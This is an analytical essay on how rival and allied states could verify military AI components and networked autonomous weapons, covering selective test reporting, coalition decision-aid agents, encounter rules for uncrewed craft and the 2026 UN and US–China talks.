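Even if every number in A's report is true, the report is weaker evidence if A chose which results to send. Suppose a sound model passes a test 95 per cent of the time, a poor one passes 10 per cent of the time, and B initially considers the two equally likely. If the states agreed on one test beforehand and A's model passed it, B should raise its estimate of the probability that the model is sound to about 90 per cent. But if A could privately run ten such tests and send only the best result, a poor model would have a 65 per cent chance of at least one pass, and the same report should raise B's estimate only to about 61 per cent.

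B could solve this by choosing the test cases, but A would object because anyone who can query a classifier can learn how to fool it. B would also reveal secrets, since realistic cases would include recordings of its own aircraft. A neutral laboratory could run B's cases on A's model and publish only the totals, but both states would have to trust it with their secrets. Detailed results would be sensitive too, since a table showing that the classifier misses slow, low-flying drones would help B attack A as well as judge the model.

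B also needs to know that the tested model is the one in service. A could publish a digital fingerprint of the tested model's file, a short code that changes if any part of the file does. An inspector at a battery could then check the installed copy against it, but A could replace that copy after the inspector left.

B might learn less than it expects even from an identical copy of A's AI agent. Richard and colleagues describe a planning agent that gives two staffs different options for the same problem, although neither staff has made a mistake. If B bought the same agent from the same supplier, it could learn the range of plans the agent tends to produce, but not which plan A's staff was looking at.

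### The assembly behind the model

State B needs four premises to infer from component tests how the whole system will behave, and state A's report supports only the first, that the component met its specification in the test. The second is that the classifier's inputs in service will resemble those in the test, which depends on fusion software that B has never seen. B also doesn't know the interfaces between the components, and it has no argument connecting the behaviour of the parts to the behaviour of the whole.

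Rules of engagement can change a system's error rate even if its software stays the same. Suppose A's batteries treat a track as hostile when the classifier's score exceeds 0.9, the threshold used in the test. In a crisis, A's commander lowers it to 0.6 to avoid missing a missile, and the rate of false hostile labels rises from one in 10,000 patrols to one in 500. At 50 patrols a month, B should now expect a false label about every ten months instead of every 17 years. The test report is still accurate for the 0.9 threshold. If A had published the error rate for every threshold, B could work out the effect of any such order, but it still wouldn't know which order was in force.

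Bad results are more informative than good ones. If the classifier had labelled a tenth of harmless aircraft hostile, B would know that the safety of its patrols depended on A's crews and other safeguards. A good result rules out only one possible cause of an accident. Rivals rarely volunteer bad results, so a regular exchange, where a missing report would be noticed, would probably be more useful than a single reassuring document.

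B can learn the most from tests of hard limits, because those limits hold whatever the rest of the assembly does. A launcher that cannot fire beyond 40 kilometres cannot hit an aircraft at 60 kilometres, even if the classifier misidentifies it. B still has to trust A to leave the limit switched on.

### What happens when the forces meet

A cannot have tested its batteries against B's real systems, so even a completely honest report of A's tests would not show how the batteries respond to them. But B knows how its own aircraft fly and can compare that with A's test conditions. Suppose A's test recordings contain only aircraft at least two kilometres apart, and B is about to deploy drones in groups of 20, spaced 100 metres apart. B can tell that A's tests don't cover these groups, but A can't. B could keep the groups away from A's coast or warn A before they fly.

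The test conditions may therefore be more useful to B than the score. But they would also show B which formations to use in an attack, so A might agree to publish only those for peacetime traffic.

A reassuring report can also make an accident more likely. Suppose the true chance that one of A's batteries fires on one of B's aircraft passing close to it is one in 100,000. With 100 close passes a year, B should expect an accident about once in 1,000 years. If B's commanders treat the report as proof of safety and allow 2,000 passes a year, they should expect one about every 50 years, although the risk per pass is the same.

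### Are the results worth exchanging?

The case for exchanging results is that they show A tests its models and has people responsible for doing so. The exchange also brings officers from both sides into regular contact, and it costs little. Some accidents start with a bad component, as the Tornado's did in part, so pressure to test components could prevent some of them. A US-sponsored declaration of 2023 on military AI, which more than 50 states have endorsed, also calls for rigorous testing throughout a system's life, but it does not oblige states to show the results to a rival.

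The nearest equivalent at the United Nations is a clause in the *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). The clause encourages states to exchange practices for the legal review of such weapons, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. B would learn something about A's standards from knowing how A conducts its reviews, but nothing about a particular classifier.

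Sceptics can reply that component results are nearly worthless because a force's behaviour depends on how its components are connected, its updates and its rules of engagement. Richard and colleagues provide the best evidence for this, although they write about single forces and coalitions of allies, not rivals. Their points about connections and memory also apply to rivals, so B might have an accurate report on an agent that no longer behaves as it did in the test.

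State B learns almost nothing from State A's component tests about how A's assembled system will behave in a crisis. But a result from a test that both sides agreed on beforehand is real evidence about the model, and knowing the test conditions helps B avoid situations that A has never examined.

A third view is that rivals should agree only on limits they can observe where their forces meet. If A's drones turn away 500 metres from B's ships, B can see this without knowing what software the drones run. An update doesn't matter as long as the drones still turn away. If B's ships record 300 encounters without a breach, B can use the rule of three to conclude with about 95 per cent confidence that the breach rate is below 1 per cent in similar conditions.

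B can't assume that A's drones will behave in a crisis as they did when B observed them, because A can change their settings on the first day. B also can't watch how decision aids behave inside A's headquarters. Even where B can observe behaviour, observation doesn't reveal its cause. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent may reorder its priorities because new intelligence has arrived or because it has misread its commander's intent, and the output looks the same in both cases. B can't tell which has happened if A's own commander can't.

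Between rivals, the third view is the most convincing because it requires the least trust. Test reports can usefully supplement rules about the encounter itself if they describe the test conditions, but they are a poor substitute for those rules.

### Allies and the coalition assembly

Allies have an easier problem because they want one another's systems to work, can train together, and have less reason to share only their best results. But connecting their national systems creates a combined system that no ally has tested.

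In Richard and colleagues' coalition scenario, several allies run AI decision aids, each under its own rules of engagement, secrecy rules and chain of authority. A coalition-level agent treats each national system as a subagent and combines the systems' ordinary-language summaries to support joint decisions, which each nation carries out through its own commanders.

Richard and colleagues think that when another nation's system joins, the change in who communicates with whom matters more than the integration itself, which engineers would regard as routine. No national authority decides on this change, and it immediately makes the certified list of connected systems out of date. Because that list also marked what each nation was answerable for, responsibility becomes less clear. The partners share a more consistent picture, but they find it harder to check the information in it.

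Suppose one nation's system reports that a boat is "cleared for engagement", which under that nation's rules means it has ignored two warnings. The nation's ally also requires someone to see a weapon on board. If the coalition agent passes the phrase to the ally's battery without the rule behind it, the crew may fire when its own law forbids it, even though both national systems used the phrase correctly.

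Secrecy can also make weak evidence look strong. One nation might share a satellite report with two partners on condition that they don't name the source. If all three nations then report the same ship to the coalition agent, it has no way to detect that the reports share a single source. In an earlier example, three relays of one report raised a justified 50 per cent estimate to 94 per cent. Within one force, a rule that every message must name its source would prevent this, but a coalition's secrecy rules may forbid naming it.

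No partner can test the combined system alone, because it would need the others' systems, their real data and the authority to freeze their software. There are also many combinations to test, since five nations can form 26 coalitions of two or more members even if none of them updates its systems.

To get round the secrecy, each nation could supply a sealed stand-in program that gives the same outputs as its real system but hides how it produces them. Testers could connect the stand-ins and look for contradictions, double counting and deadlocks. Each nation would reveal only what its partners will see in service anyway. But nations would have to replace the stand-ins after every update, and the stand-ins would leave out the crews, so the partners would still need joint exercises. NATO already runs a yearly interoperability exercise, CWIX, in which members connect national systems and check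 that they can exchange data.

Richard and colleagues suggest expiry conditions for test evidence. These would suit a coalition well, because an approval could lapse whenever a nation joins or leaves. They also want a named owner for any remaining uncertainty. This may be the harder condition for a coalition to meet, since no nation is likely to accept responsibility for an ally's secret software.

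### Rules for the encounter itself

Two uncrewed boats, one from state A and one from state B, are heading straight at each other. A programmed its boat to avoid collisions by turning right, and B programmed its boat to turn left. Because the boats face each other, both turn towards the same side of the channel and remain on a collision course. Each boat avoided every collision in its own trials, where it met only boats of its own kind. The international collision regulations already solve this problem for ships by requiring both vessels to turn right. Rival navies could commit their uncrewed boats to the same rule, which would reveal only one fact about each navy's software.

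After years of collisions and near misses between their navies, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972. It forbade simulated attacks on the other side's ships, set out signals, and provided for regular meetings to review incidents, but did not require either navy to describe its weapons. In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar international autonomous incidents agreement to reduce accidental escalation and uncertainty about whether a person intended an autonomous craft's actions.

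The older agreement relied on captains' judgement. It told ships watching others to avoid "embarrassing or endangering" them, which an experienced officer understands but a programmer can't implement without distances and speeds. An agreement for autonomous craft would therefore have to be more precise, and precise rules are easier to exploit. If A's drones always turn away at 500 metres, B can push them out of an area by sailing towards them.

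The parties would also have to show which craft were operating without a crew, perhaps by a marking or a radio signal. This could make those craft more tempting targets, because seizing a craft is a much graver act when a crew is on board. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea and returned it five days later.

Governments use hotlines after an incident. The caller has to admit that something went wrong and say whether anyone ordered it, so its own staff must already know. The Gettysburg's strike group took almost five minutes to order a ceasefire, and a call between governments would take longer. A hotline could therefore do little about a five-minute exchange, though it might prevent the next one. The other side also has to answer, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an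 American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

| Measure | What each side has to reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of component test results | Scores, test conditions and perhaps weaknesses | How the fielded assembly behaves |
| Sealed stand-ins, among allies | Outputs that partners would see in service | Crews and later updates |
| Conduct rules for autonomous craft | Distances, speeds and the direction of turns | Whether the rules survive a crisis |
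| Incidents agreement | Which craft are uncrewed, and some account of each incident | Systems that never meet in the open |
| Hotline | That a fault occurred, and whether anyone gave an order | Exchanges too fast for a call |

### The diplomacy at the end of 2026

The United States and China have begun to set up a channel for AI incidents. Washington announced it on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, along with a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. Another exchange is due by November. China's statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference in names matters because an incident channel depends on both sides agreeing about what they are discussing. Either state could at least use the channel to say that nobody ordered an attack, but neither is required to disclose test results through it.

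The multilateral work takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. Its expert group adopted a set of elements for a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons in early September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years.

Under the group's draft of December 2025, states should test and evaluate these weapons, including in realistic simulations of operational use, to understand their capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects. They should also review modifications that significantly affect targeting. The draft prohibits using such a weapon if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects as the law of war requires. A state that had tested only the components of a networked weapon would find it hard to show that it met this condition.

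The draft does not address how one state's systems behave when they meet another's, but one measure it mentions, restricting the number of engagements a weapon can undertake by itself, would still help. If each side's entire force could make at most ten engagements before a person had to intervene, an automated exchange would stop after at most 20, however strongly each side's systems reacted to the other's. However, the draft applies the restriction to each weapon, so a force with 100 weapons limited to ten engagements each could make 1,000.

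Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text adopted after the final negotiations removes references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, design and development. Human Rights Watch blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening the text. The first four terms are also absent from the December draft, so Human Rights Watch must be comparing the adopted text with another version.

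The requirement to anticipate effects survived in some form. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, described measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life. These were based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. He did not single out testing.

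The adopted definition comes closer to the idea of an assembly, describing a lethal autonomous weapon as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari doubts the chair's view that the two wordings mean the same thing. In a network, one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it and a separate unit may fire, and these roles can change with the circumstances. Sari concludes that the combination that counts as the weapon isn't fixed and may not be possible to determine in advance.

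If the weapon is the combination, a state that wants to understand its effects has to test the combination, which may not exist until the engagement begins. Sari adds that components that are not weapons themselves might need legal review because they could contribute to an attack. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires each state party to review new weapons for itself, so even a review that included these components would not oblige A to show B anything.

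The treaty's review conference in November reached a compromise that gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The member states did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, which the UN secretary-general had wanted them to conclude by the end of 2026. Human Rights Watch reported in September that Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, had counted 70 of the treaty's parties, a majority, in favour of negotiating a binding instrument. But the members decide by consensus, and Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that states should choose their own forms of human control. Scharre had earlier told the Carnegie Council that getting everyone in this forum to agree was hard and that the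 technology was moving faster than the diplomacy.

In August, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, welcomed the draft elements but asked for several critical additions (ICRC, 2026). After the November conference it called again for a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. Of all these proposals, this one bears most directly on emergent behaviour, since a weapon can be predictable alone and unpredictable in a network. To enforce such a ban, states would have to settle whether "unpredictable" describes the weapon on a test range, the network it belongs to, or that network when it meets a rival's. A state can use component tests to show predictability only in the first case.
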